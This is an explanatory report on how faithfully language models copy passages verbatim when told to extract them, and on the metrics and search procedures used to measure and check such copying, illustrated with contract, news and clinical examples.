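# Whether language models copy text verbatim when told to, and how to measure it

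## What an instruction to extract asks of a language model

A lawyer reviewing a supply contract can paste it into a chatbot such as ChatGPT and ask it to copy out every termination clause word for word. Law firms usually give this job to junior staff. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *ContractEval* that finding clauses is a common first step of contract review, and that it can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and sometimes confirms only that nothing prevents a deal. Similarly, a clinician may want the exact sentence of a treatment guideline, and a programmer may want an access key copied from a configuration file. The copy must be exact because a single wrong character can stop a program from running or change the meaning of a legal passage (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *When Copying Is Hard*).

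An extractive instruction asks a language model to return passages from a document with their wording unchanged. The document, which the user supplies, is called the source text. The user hopes to receive a set of spans, which are unbroken stretches of text with a definite start and end.

The terms "extractive" and "abstractive" come from research on automatic summarisation. An extractive summary consists of sentences selected from the document, whereas an abstractive one conveys the document's content in new wording. *Extractive Summarization via ChatGPT for Faithful Summary Generation* (Zhang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) gives the usual case for each: abstractive summaries are more flexible and repeat themselves less, but they can contain ungrammatical or false statements, while extractive summaries stay faithful to the original. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin,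 2024) applies the distinction to question answering and adds three kinds of output between the two. It calls an answer extractive if it is made up of the source's own words, and abstractive if the material has been reworded, pruned, supplemented or logically transformed. Pruning is easy to overlook because a sentence that has lost its last clause still contains only original words, even though it is no longer quite what the author wrote.

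### From labelling sentences to writing them out

Before large language models, most extractive systems selected existing sentences instead of generating text. The standard design trains a model to estimate how likely each sentence in a document is to belong in the summary. A program then copies the few highest-scoring sentences from the stored file and joins them together. Such a system can select the wrong sentences, but it cannot change their wording, because the model only scores them and the program does the copying.

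A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are short units such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. The user's prompt, here the instruction and the source text, enters the model's context, which is all the text the model can take into account at one time. From the context, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Decoding then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The chosen token joins the context, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer.

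If *x* is the source text, *r* the instruction and *y*₁ to *y*ₜ the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product of one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x, r) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, x, r)$$

Nothing in this product requires a token of the answer to match the next token of the source text. The source text and the instruction only shift the probabilities. In a capable model, the next word of the source text usually gets far more probability than any alternative, so copying mostly works. But a synonym, a corrected misspelling or an early full stop always keeps some probability, and ordinary decoding has no step that checks each token against the source text and rejects those that differ.

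Small risks of error also add up over a long passage. If a model copies each token correctly 999 times in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will copy a 300-token clause perfectly about 74% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and some tokens are much riskier than others. But it shows why a model that rarely makes mistakes on a short quotation might still be unsafe for copying a page of contract text.

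Stronger wording in the prompt makes a faithful copy more likely but does not ensure one. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told fourteen language models to support each clinical claim with a short quotation, copied verbatim from a medical guideline in the context. Because "an instruction is not a guarantee", they also had a program compare every quotation with the guideline.

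The older design is still in use. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to label each token in an excerpt from a research paper as evidence for a user's query or not. Software converts the labels into character positions and returns the text at those positions. Because the model labels tokens instead of sentences, a span can begin or end mid-sentence. The system can therefore cut a passage in the wrong place, but the wording it returns is always the paper's own.

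### Choosing, reproducing and stopping

When a program copies whole sentences that a model has labelled, the model has one job, which is to choose. A language model that writes out its answer has to choose the right passage, reproduce it, and stop at its end. It can fail at any one of these while doing the other two perfectly. Take an invented contract with these three provisions:

> 8.1 This Agreement renews each January unless a party objects.
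>
> 9.1 Either party may terminate this Agreement on thirty days' written notice, provided that it has paid all invoices.
>
> 9.2 The Supplier shall send notices by courier.

A user asks for the termination clause, which is 9.1.

**Choosing.** The model returns 8.1, complete and correct to the letter. It has copied the wrong clause.

Real requests can be hard to interpret because a phrase like "every termination clause" does not specify what counts as one. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), a comparison of models on contract extraction, has separate fields for termination, termination for cause, termination for convenience, the consequences of termination and the notice window. Of the contracts used to develop its model, 98.5% had a termination provision but 64.8% had a notice window. A lawyer who asks for every termination clause may or may not want all five.

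Sometimes the correct response is to extract nothing. *ContractEval* draws on a collection of real contracts in which trained law students marked 41 types of clause, and about 70% of its 4,128 contract-question pairs have no matching text. Liu and colleagues therefore tell each model to return only the sentences that directly address the question, or "no related clause" if there are none. Returning too much text is also a problem, because a person has to read it. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026), a study of the same contract collection, evaluates an extraction assistant by how many relevant passages it recovers and how much unnecessary text it returns with them.

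Fields other than law may have no settled categories to rely on. Recski and colleagues marked up research papers by hand for a query about parsing algorithms. They kept one 92-character sentence from a 4,700-character section of one paper, and 1,447 of the 1,902 characters in a section of another. They concede that perhaps only a parsing specialist could make these choices reliably.

**Reproducing.** The model finds 9.1 and starts and ends the extract in the right places, but it writes "thirty days' prior notice" where the contract has "thirty days' written notice". The altered sentence reads just as well, but it no longer says the notice must be written, so a phone call would seem to be enough.

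In a real case of this kind, reported by Zhang and colleagues in *When Copying Is Hard*, a model copying a long random key changed one capital P to lowercase and got every token around it right. Copying can fail even when the model doesn't have to choose what to copy. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to repeat entire strings made of two symbols. The strings fitted easily within the models' contexts, but every model failed on a substantial share of them, which the researchers attribute to how models keep track of position. The strings were deliberately chosen to be highly repetitive, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary prose. But with ordinary prose too, having the text in the context does not ensure an exact copy.

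A model told to extract a clause must stop in the right place. If it copies 9.1 only as far as "written notice", every character matches the contract, but the condition about unpaid invoices is missing. If it continues into 9.2, it presents the courier rule as part of the termination clause. Both are boundary errors, as is a copy that starts too early or too late.

Zhang and colleagues report an early stop of this sort in *When Copying Is Hard*. They asked a model for the full procedure used to introduce DNA into cells in a scientific article. The model ended its answer at the first full stop, leaving out the sentence on the control cells, which a reader needs to interpret the experiment. Some prompts are written to prevent this. *LegalHalluLens* (2026), an audit of invented content in legal AI, instructs the model to return all spans that carry a clause's operative meaning, "including exceptions,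 carve-outs, conditions, notice periods, and cross-references". This helps define where a clause ends, but the model still has to find that point in the text.

The three failures differ in how easily a user can catch them. Searching the contract for the returned text reveals the swapped word, because "thirty days' prior notice" does not occur in it. The search does not reveal the other two failures, because clause 8.1 and the shortened 9.1 both appear in the contract.

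### Four outcomes for a returned passage

A passage that a model presents as a copy falls into one of four categories, judged by its wording alone. The examples below are based on the words "Either party may terminate this Agreement on thirty days' written notice".

| Outcome | What the model returns | Relation to the source text |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Either party may terminate this Agreement on thirty days' written notice | Identical, character for character |
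| Changed only in format | Either party may terminate this agreement on thirty days’ written notice | Same words; a capital letter and the style of an apostrophe differ |
| Reworded | Each side can end this Agreement by giving thirty days' notice in writing | Same meaning in other words |
| Invented | Either party may terminate this Agreement at once if the other becomes insolvent | No basis in the document |

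The division follows *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), in which six language models answered veterinary questions and backed each claim with excerpts from research articles. A program first looked for each excerpt in the cited article. A language model then sorted the excerpts that the program could not find into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications. The sorting model agreed with human labels on 89% of the excerpts in a test sample. A program can therefore detect a verbatim copy by comparing text, but telling the other three outcomes apart can take judgement, which is sometimes wrong.

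Whether a formatting change is harmless depends on how the text will be used. A reader checking a medical quotation will not care whether an apostrophe is straight or curly. But contracts often capitalise the terms they define, so "agreement" and "Agreement" may not mean the same thing, and an access key will not work if a capital P becomes a small p.

The order of the table also doesn't match the danger to the reader. If the model had written "sixty days" instead of "thirty days", ten of the eleven words would still be right, but the passage would count as invented, because Kartáč and colleagues classify an excerpt that way when any part of it is fabricated. A loose paraphrase that kept the thirty days would do the lawyer less harm.

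The four outcomes cover only wording, so a passage can do well on them and still not be what the user asked for. In the 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, the prompt described ChatGPT as "an extractive summarizer" and told it to extract sentences from a news story about a high-wire performer. One sentence in the story opens "Tough challenge: the 36-year-old daredevil will walk atop the Orlando Eye". ChatGPT returned it without the first two words and with a capital on "The". The wording it returned differs from the source only in format, but as a copy of the sentence it has a boundary error because it starts two words late. The prompt used the word "extract" but never "unchanged", so it did not rule out tidying up what looks like a photo caption.

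### Supplied text and remembered text

An extractive instruction applies to text in the context, where both the model and the user can consult it. People also ask models for quotations without supplying a document, such as the opening lines of a well-known novel. The model must then reconstruct the words from whatever training left in its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, because the prompt contains no text to copy or to check the answer against.

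Researchers in privacy and copyright use "extraction" in yet another sense, to mean recovering a model's training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measures how likely a model is to produce passages of books that it has memorised. For one passage of *Orlando*, Llama 2 70B had a probability of less than 0.001 of producing the exact text and about 0.41 of producing it with at most five small edits. The differences were in punctuation. Such a near miss matters to these researchers because it suggests that the model has stored the book, although a user who wanted the exact words would consider it a failure.

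A single answer can still mix the two sources of text. Recski and colleagues note that language models tend to override the documents they are given with what they absorbed in training. This seems likely to happen with a negotiated contract that differs from a standard form by a few words, because the model may revert to the standard wording. A test can exclude memory by using text that no model can have seen. For part of their benchmark in *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang and colleagues generated random key files. A model can neither remember the characters in these files nor guess them from the meaning, so a correct copy has to come from the context.

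## Measuring how much of an output is copied

A language model can use only words from the source text and still write a sentence that the source does not contain. Some measures of copying count whole sentences and others count short sequences of words, so they often disagree about the same output. Some of the best-known scores in summarisation do not measure copying at all.

The story about the high-wire performer Nik Wallenda, from the 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, is a good example because the paper prints the full eleven-sentence article and several summaries. When told to extract sentences, ChatGPT returned the article's first two sentences intact, then its fifth in the altered form described earlier, without "Tough challenge:". When told to write a summary, ChatGPT reworded the story in three sentences of its own. Zhang and colleagues did not score copying in these texts, so the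 figures below are new calculations from the printed wording. Except where exact characters matter, they ignore letter case and punctuation and count a term such as "36-year-old" as one word.

### Whole sentences

The strictest common measure is the exact-copy rate:

$$\text{exact-copy rate} = \frac{\text{output sentences found character for character in the source text}}{\text{all output sentences}}$$

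ChatGPT's extract scores 2/3 and its reworded summary 0/3. The rate's weakness is that it counts a sentence with one changed capital letter as a failure, the same as a sentence the model made up. A reader therefore can't tell from a score of 2/3 whether the remaining third is nearly right or completely wrong.

The rate also depends on how the program matches sentences. If it ignores case and searches for each returned sentence anywhere in the article, ChatGPT's third sentence counts as a match, because the article contains everything from "the 36-year-old" onwards. The rate then rises to 3/3, even though ChatGPT left out the beginning of that sentence.

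Comparing each returned sentence with a list of complete source sentences avoids this problem, but the program has to divide the source text correctly. One sentence in the Wallenda article ends with a full stop followed by a closing quotation mark. A program that starts a new sentence only where a space directly follows a full stop would join this sentence to the next one, and a perfect copy of either sentence alone would then not match anything in the list.

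### New word sequences

A more graded approach is to count short sequences. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words, so a bigram has two words and a trigram has three. The share of novel n-grams is:

$$\text{novelty}_n = \frac{\text{n-grams in the output that do not occur in the source text}}{\text{all n-grams in the output}}$$

In ChatGPT's reworded summary, 39 of the 74 bigrams (53%) and 58 of the 73 trigrams (79%) are new. In its extract, none of the 58 bigrams is new, even though ChatGPT cut words off the start of a sentence. The cut creates no new bigram inside the sentence, and the bigram at the join, "29 The", happens to occur elsewhere in the article. Novelty therefore separates rewording from copying well but is poor at detecting shortened sentences.

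A summary can also have many novel n-grams because the model made errors, and an n-gram count does not distinguish these from skilful paraphrases. *Get To The Point* (2017) introduced the pointer-generator, a summarisation model that can generate a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the article. A baseline model without the copying mechanism produced more novel n-grams, but these included miscopied words and fabrications. In one summary, the baseline wrote "destabilize" where the article had the rarer word "thwart".

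The same paper reports that the pointer-generator copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human-written reference summaries. *StructSum* (2020) used the pointer-generator as a baseline and reports a whole-sentence copying rate of 51.7% for it. A separately trained copy of the model or a looser matching rule could explain the gap. Copying rates from different papers are not safe to compare unless both papers explain how they counted.

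### The longest shared run

Another way to score copying, borrowed from plagiarism detection, is to find the longest sequence that the output shares with the source text and divide its length by the length of the output:

$$\text{longest-common-sequence score} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common sequence}}{|S|}$$

Here |*S*| is the number of words in the output *S*. The score depends heavily on whether the sequence may have gaps. In ChatGPT's extract, the longest unbroken run covers 45 of the 59 words, which gives 0.76. A longest common subsequence must keep the words in order but may skip words in either text. By that measure, all 59 words match and the score is 1.00.

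Allowing gaps is risky when the copy must be exact. For example, a model asked to copy the invented termination clause from the previous section might return "Either party may terminate this Agreement, provided that it has paid all invoices". The subsequence score is 1.00 because every word is in the clause and in the right order, even though the thirty days' written notice is missing from the middle.

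Forbidding gaps creates a different problem, because the score then ignores everything outside the longest run. Cibils, Musat and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse Beam Search for Increased Novelty in Abstractive Summarization*, point out that a summary stitched together from two copied passages can score the same as one that is half copied and half new. They propose a score that adds up the contributions of all the long shared runs. If *s* is the length of a run as a share of the output, the score is:

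$$\text{extraction score} = \sum_{s} s\left(e^{s-1} - \frac{1-s}{e}\right)$$

The score ranges from 0 for an output with no shared runs to 1 for an output copied in one piece. Several short runs count for less than one long run of the same total length. This discount makes sense for Cibils and colleagues, who wanted to discourage summarisation models from copying long passages.

But it makes the score a poor test of whether a model followed an extractive instruction. ChatGPT's extract, which consists of two runs, scores 0.58 although every word in it comes from the article. Three equally long sentences copied perfectly from different parts of a document would score only 0.27, because they were not adjacent in the source.

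### Fragment coverage and fragment density

The two measures that researchers now use most often to describe copying come from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*. They had collected 1.3 million news articles with summaries by authors and editors at 38 publications, and they wanted to describe how much each publication's summaries borrow from the articles. Their algorithm divides an output into fragments, which are word sequences that also occur in the source text:

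1. Start at the first word of the output and find every place where that word occurs in the source text.
2. At each of these places, count how many consecutive words agree with the output.
3. Keep the longest match as a fragment. If the word does not occur in the source text at all, mark it as new.
4. Move to the next output word after the fragment, or after the new word, and repeat until the output ends.

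ChatGPT's reworded summary begins "Daredevil Nik Wallenda plans to walk untethered atop the 400-foot Orlando Eye". The algorithm finds the fragment "Daredevil Nik Wallenda", marks "plans" as new, and then finds "to walk", "untethered", "atop the" and "400-foot Orlando Eye". The article also contains the four-word sequence "the 400-foot Orlando Eye", but the algorithm misses it because it is greedy, meaning that it takes the longest match at each step, and it has already used "the" in "atop the".

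With |*f*| as the number of words in a fragment *f*, the two measures are:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f}|f| \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f}|f|^2$$

Coverage is the share of the output's words that belong to a fragment. Density is the sum of the squared fragment lengths divided by the number of words in the output, so longer fragments raise it more. Grusky and colleagues give the example of a ten-word summary with one fragment of three words and one of four. Its coverage is (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7 and its density is (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5.

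Density is the average length of the fragment to which each word belongs, with new words counting as zero. Later papers sometimes describe it differently. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026), on generating biomedical abstracts, calls it the average length of the fragments, which would be 3.5 in the ten-word example. *SinBrief* (2026), on summarising Sinhala legal documents, calls it the average squared length of the fragments, which would be 12.5. Both papers cite Grusky and colleagues and may well have used the original formula, but a programmer who followed either description would get the wrong number.

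Zhang and colleagues also print two flawless extracts of the Wallenda article. A program produced one by selecting the source sentences that best matched a reference summary. ChatGPT produced the other when the prompt included examples of good extracts.

| Output | Exact-copy rate | Novel bigrams | Longest unbroken run ÷ length | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract selected by a program | 3/3 | 0 of 54 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 30.8 |
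| ChatGPT's extract, with examples in the prompt | 3/3 | 1 of 60 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 36.5 |
| ChatGPT's extract, without examples | 2/3 | 0 of 58 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 37.6 |
| ChatGPT's reworded summary | 0/3 | 39 of 74 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 2.4 |

Every measure separates the reworded summary from the extracts, but only the exact-copy rate shows that one of the extracts contains an altered sentence. Coverage is 1.00 for all three extracts, and density is highest for the one with the altered sentence.

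Density is high there mainly because the article's first two sentences are adjacent, so the algorithm treats them as one fragment of 44 words. The article's next sentence and the sentence that ChatGPT shortened both begin with "The", which extends the match by one word. The fragments are therefore 45 and 14 words long, giving a density of (45² + 14²)/59 = 37.6. Dividing the extract at the actual join, into 44 and 15 words, would give 36.6.

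If fragments have to end where sentences end, the lengths become 19, 25 and 15 words and the density drops to 20.5. The same rule gives 20.9 for ChatGPT's flawless extract and 18.4 for the program's. A decision about sentence boundaries, which a paper might not mention, can therefore nearly halve the score of the same output.

Density also depends on the length of the output. Its maximum is |*S*|, which an output reaches only if the whole output is a single fragment. A perfect copy of one 20-word sentence scores 20, well below the 37.6 of ChatGPT's flawed extract. Density scores are therefore comparable only between outputs of similar length, unless the researcher divides each score by its maximum.

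Neither measure reflects how the fragments fit together. Suppose a model reads the invented contract and writes "Either party shall send notices by courier". The words "Either party" come from clause 9.1 and the rest comes from clause 9.2, so coverage is 1.00. But the contract places this duty on the Supplier alone, so the model has added an obligation for the other party. Grusky and colleagues acknowledge that the words of an article, in a new order, can convey ideas that the article does not contain.

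### Common words and long sources

Coverage tends to be high even when nobody has tried to copy. In *SCURank* (2026), nine large language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote three-sentence summaries of news articles. Their summaries had an average coverage of 0.83 and an average density of 2.70, compared with 0.81 and 2.07 for human-written summaries. ChatGPT's reworded Wallenda summary, with a coverage of 0.81 and a density of 2.4, is therefore typical. In the same study, small models trained on summaries by larger ones copied much more. Their coverage rose only to 0.93 to 0.98, but their density ranged from 6.0 to 18.5. When coverage is high, small differences in it can therefore hide large differences in copying.

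Common words account for much of the overlap. Of the 61 matched words in the reworded Wallenda summary, 10 are single-word fragments, including "a", "has" and "been". Another 26 are in two-word fragments such as "on April" and "for the". Any long English text will contain many of these.

Longer source texts contain more of these accidental matches. *A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal* (2020) pairs short human-written summaries of news events with groups of articles about each event. Coverage rose as the researchers added more articles to the groups, even though the summaries stayed the same. Similarly, a sentence that a model invented about a 300-page contract could have high coverage just because most of its words occur somewhere in the contract.

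A minimum fragment length removes most accidental matches. For the reworded Wallenda summary, coverage falls as the minimum rises:

| Shortest fragment that counts | Reworded summary | ChatGPT's extract without examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 2 words | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 3 words | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5 words | 0.16 | 1.00 |

A minimum match length of three words is enough to make the contrast clear. Some programs may apply a minimum by accident. The pseudocode in *Newsroom* contains a comparison that, followed literally, discards one-word matches, although they count according to the accompanying text. A program that copied this comparison would give the reworded summary a score of 0.68 instead of 0.81.

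A high minimum length makes coincidental matches very unlikely but excludes short copies. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measures how much of a book a model can reproduce from memory, and counts only stretches of 50 tokens that the model generates with a sufficiently high probability. This suits a study of whole books but would miss any copying of the invented termination clause, which has 18 words. The study defines "coverage" as the share of the book's characters that lie in such stretches, whereas in *Newsroom* it is a share of the output.

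Researchers can also remove common words, known as stop words, before matching. Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, a study of summaries of company financial reports. They compared each summary sentence with each report sentence, counting a matched run of *m* words as *m* + 0.1*m*² to give longer matches a bonus. They then divided the total by the number of words left in the summary sentence after removing stop words, and classed the sentence as extractive if the resulting score exceeded 0.8. By this measure, 31% to 42% of the sentences in summaries by Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 were extractive.

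These percentages do not measure how many sentences were copied exactly. A full copy of a sentence with *n* remaining words has one run of length *n*, so its score is (*n* + 0.1*n*²)/*n* = 1 + 0.1*n*, which is above 1. A sentence that scores between 0.8 and 1 therefore cannot be an exact copy. For example, one summary sentence that scored 0.85 has "confidential settlement" where the report has "confidential agreement".

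A sentence can get the highest possible score without being an exact copy. One summary states that "accumulated deficit was $112.3 million", whereas the report has "we had an accumulated deficit of $112.3 million". Removing stop words leaves seven words in the summary's sentence, all in one matching run, so it scores the maximum of 1.70. The rewording is harmless here, but many standard lists of stop words include "not", and a program using such a list would overlook a missing negation.

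### Why ROUGE and BERTScore do not measure copying

Summarisation papers often report ROUGE scores, which *ROUGE* (2004) defines as counts of the n-grams, word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with ideal summaries written by people. Readers can easily mistake these scores for a measure of copying, but the usual calculation doesn't compare the summary with the source text.

In the Wallenda example, the output that copies less has the higher bigram score. ChatGPT's reworded summary shares seven of the reference summary's 51 bigrams, and its extract shares three, although more than half of the reworded summary's own bigrams are new. The reworded summary scores higher mainly because, like the reference summary, it mentions Wallenda's walks across the Grand Canyon and Niagara Falls and between Chicago skyscrapers. The extract covers only the plan for the new stunt.

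Across many articles, however, systems that copy tend to score higher on ROUGE. *Get To The Point* argues that keeping an article's own wording is safer because any article has many good summaries, and a system cannot predict which new phrases the human writer chose. The results in *SCURank* are consistent with this explanation. A small model's density was higher when its training summaries were ranked by ROUGE than when they were ranked by any other method tested. ROUGE and copying are related, but one cannot infer from a model's ROUGE score how exactly it copied.

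A researcher can also calculate ROUGE against the source text. *The Extractive-Abstractive Axis* (Teneva, 2023) reports scores of 0.91, 0.47 and 0.32 for three summaries of a story about a panda cub, using ROUGE-L, the version based on the longest common subsequence. These scores reflect overlap with the story, but here too a high score doesn't rule out changed wording. The summary that scored 0.91 replaces the story's "explosion of cuteness" with "video".

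BERTScore compares texts by meaning. It uses a neural network to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in context, and then matches words with similar embeddings. Because the documents had no reference summaries, *SinBrief* uses BERTScore to compare each summary with its source document. It also reports coverage and density.

Using the source text this way still doesn't make BERTScore a test of copying, because a good paraphrase is supposed to score well. BERTScore is also unlikely to reveal a small but serious change. If a model writes "prior notice" instead of "written notice", 17 of the clause's 18 words stay the same, and the score would probably fall only slightly.

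### What to report

How much of an output appears to be copied can depend heavily on the measure. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) used a language model to draw "key facts", short statements of single pieces of information, from documents such as news stories and medical papers. Only 3.88% of the key facts were identical to a source sentence. Another 14.08% were more than 90% similar, judged by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. The average n-gram overlap with the source documents was 0.60. Readers given only the last figure might think the model had copied most of the text.

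The 90% threshold is also more lenient than it sounds. Replacing "written" with "prior" in the invented clause takes five single-character changes in a text of 113 characters. The altered clause is about 96% similar to the original, so it would count as a near-exact match.

A report on copying should state whether it counts whole sentences, quotations, words or characters. It should also state whether a shortened sentence counts as a match, how long a fragment must be to count, and whether fragments may cross sentence boundaries. If it gives an average, it should state what is being averaged. For example, if one output is a single exactly copied sentence and another is nine altered sentences, the mean of the two outputs' exact-copy rates is 50%, but only 10% of all the sentences are exact copies.

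The report should also list any differences in case, punctuation, spacing or stop words that the program ignores (its normalisation). These choices also affect tests of a single quotation.

Finally, it should give at least one strict score and one graded score. For the extract ChatGPT produced without examples, it would be enough to say that two of the three sentences occur in the article character for character and that, ignoring case and punctuation, all 59 words lie in shared fragments of at least three words. A reader could infer that the third sentence is probably a light edit of the article's wording. If coverage measured the same way were only 0.75, the model would more likely have written the third sentence itself.

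## Checking whether a quotation is in the source

To test whether a model has quoted a document exactly, a program can search the source text for the quotation. A strict search rejects a faithful quotation over one curly apostrophe, while a loose search can accept a quotation that has lost the word "not". A careful check therefore runs several searches, from strict to loose, and records which one each quotation passed:

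1. Search the source text for the quotation exactly as the model returned it.
2. Remove harmless differences, such as letter case and spacing, from both texts and search again.
3. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, search for the pieces on either side of it.
4. If nothing has matched, find the passage that most resembles the quotation.
5. Have a person or a model compare the two and decide whether the difference is a change of format, a paraphrase or an invention.

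In *Verifiable by Construction*, the study of quotations from clinical guidelines, Zhang and colleagues use the first three steps and call the results exact, normalised and elided matches. They count a quotation as verbatim if it matches in any of these ways, but also report each kind of match separately. This is useful because the rates can differ a lot. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 45% of quotations matched exactly and 69% matched in at least one of the three ways.

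### Exact search

An exact search requires every character to match, including spaces and punctuation. It takes little time even for a very large collection. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, checked 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals with one database query, which took about eleven minutes.

Zhang and colleagues tell each model to name the guideline section it is quoting, and they search only that section. A real sentence from the guideline therefore fails if the model names the wrong section. Searching less text also makes chance matches rarer, which matters for short quotations, because a phrase like "in older adults" probably occurs many times in a long guideline.

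An exact match shows that the words are in the source text, but the model may have cut them out of a sentence that says something else. Take an invented sentence from a drug trial:

> The drug did not reduce mortality in patients over 65

If the source says "did not reduce mortality in patients over 65" and a model returns only "reduce mortality in patients over 65", the quotation is exact but seems to report a benefit. No text search will catch this, but the program can at least show the reader the whole sentence around each match.

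### Search after normalisation

Normalisation removes differences that the user doesn't care about. The program must apply the same operations to the quotation and the source text before it compares them. Zhang and colleagues use these:

- convert characters to one standard Unicode form, since computers can store a letter such as "é" in more than one way
- change capitals to lower case
- replace curly quotation marks and the various dashes with their plain keyboard versions
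- reduce each run of spaces, tabs and line breaks to a single space
- delete the guideline's own reference markers, list bullets and table markup
- close up the gaps that these deletions leave before punctuation marks.

*ResearchQA* (2026), a test of question answering on scientific papers, found that an exact search regularly missed faithful quotations because the software that extracts text from PDFs had damaged the text. The software left hyphens where words broke across lines, put spaces inside words and kept ligatures, which are single characters for letter pairs such as "fi". The benchmark's program normalises the quotation and the source and, if they still don't match, removes all spaces and tries again.

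Each operation hides some real differences. Ignoring case makes "Agreement" and "agreement" identical. Deleting hyphens at line breaks can turn "re-sign" into "resign", a serious change in an employment contract. NFKC, a common Unicode normalization form, turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so 10⁵ becomes 105. The right list of operations therefore depends on the document. For program code and access keys, it is safest to skip this step.

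None of the operations listed above deletes an ordinary word, so if the model writes "The drug did reduce mortality in patients over 65", the quotation fails both the exact and the normalised search.

### Quotations with ellipses

Writers often use an ellipsis to leave out part of a long sentence, and some models do too. When Kartáč and colleagues allowed for ellipses in *VetScore*, the share of GPT-5.4's excerpts that matched rose from 80% to 95%.

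The rule in *Verifiable by Construction* splits the quotation at each ellipsis and requires every piece to occur in the cited section, in the original order. It ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, and at least two pieces must remain. This is a sensible test of whether the words are genuine, but it puts no limit on what the model leaves out. The following quotation passes:

> The drug did … reduce mortality in patients over 65

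The two pieces have 12 and 36 characters and occur in the right order, but the ellipsis has replaced "not". A model could even write "The drug did … greatly … reduce mortality in patients over 65", because "greatly" has seven characters and the rule ignores it. Pieces can also come from different sentences, so the rule would accept the false duty from the previous section if the model wrote it as "Either party … shall send notices by courier".

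A stricter rule could reject short pieces instead of ignoring them, and could require all the pieces to come from one sentence. That would catch the last two examples but not the first. Since the program has located the pieces, it can also show the reader the words between them, including the missing "not".

### Approximate matching

Approximate or "fuzzy" matching gives a quotation a score for its resemblance to a passage, instead of a yes or no. One common score comes from a standard tool in the programming language Python:

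$$\text{ratio} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

The ratio is 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching elements (characters or words) and *T* is the total number of elements in both texts. Identical texts score 1. The documentation's example compares "abcd" with "bcde". Three letters match and the two strings have eight letters between them, so the ratio is (2 × 3)/8 = 0.75.

The other common measure is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of characters or words you must insert, delete or substitute to turn one text into the other, so a lower distance means a closer match.

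Both measures need a passage of about the same length as the quotation. If a program compared a perfect 50-character quotation with a whole 10,000-character document, the ratio would be 100/10,050, or about 0.01. The program therefore has to try many short passages and keep the best score.

Python's tool can also give a good copy of a long passage a misleadingly low score when it compares texts character by character. If the second text has at least 200 elements, the tool by default treats any element that makes up more than 1% of it as junk, according to a copy of its documentation in the Chromium code repository. In ordinary English, that includes most letters. The tool checks only the second text for these elements, so swapping the two texts can also change the score. Setting the *autojunk* option to false turns this rule off.

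The more serious problem is that similar spelling is a poor guide to similar meaning. The table compares four altered versions of the invented sentence with the original, using scores calculated for this report.

| Returned quotation | Meaning | Ratio by characters | Word edits ÷ words returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug did not reduce mortality in patients over 85 | Changed | 0.98 | 1/10 = 10% |
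| The drug did reduce mortality in patients over 65 | Reversed | 0.96 | 1/9 = 11% |
| The drug failed to reduce mortality in patients over 65 | Same | 0.93 | 2/10 = 20% |
| The drug did not reduce mortality in patients over the age of 65 | Same | 0.91 | 3/13 = 23% |

The two versions that would mislead a doctor score higher than the two faithful ones, so no threshold on either measure could accept the faithful versions and reject the misleading ones. In the version without "not", all 49 characters match the original's 53, so the ratio is 2 × 49 / (49 + 53) = 0.96. Its fragment coverage is 1.00, because "The drug did" and "reduce mortality in patients over 65" both occur in the source.

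Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the same error lowers the ratio less in a longer quotation. If a 300-character passage loses "not" and the space after it, the ratio is 0.993. If a 53-character quotation loses only its last full stop, the ratio is 0.990. A threshold between these values would accept the dangerous omission of "not" and reject the harmless omission of a full stop.

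### Thresholds in use

Researchers have set their thresholds well below these scores. At a threshold ratio of *r*, a model could delete up to 2(1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*) of a passage from the middle and still pass. That is a third of the passage at a threshold of 0.8, 46% at 0.7 and 57% at 0.6.

In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract facts about climate models from 2,000 papers and return the supporting passage for each fact. Their formal definition of the check requires the passage to occur in the paper, but their program uses a fuzzy match, for which they tried thresholds of 70%, 75% and 80%. An exact search would have been unfair to the model, because they had told it to replace expressions such as "it" and "this model" with full names.

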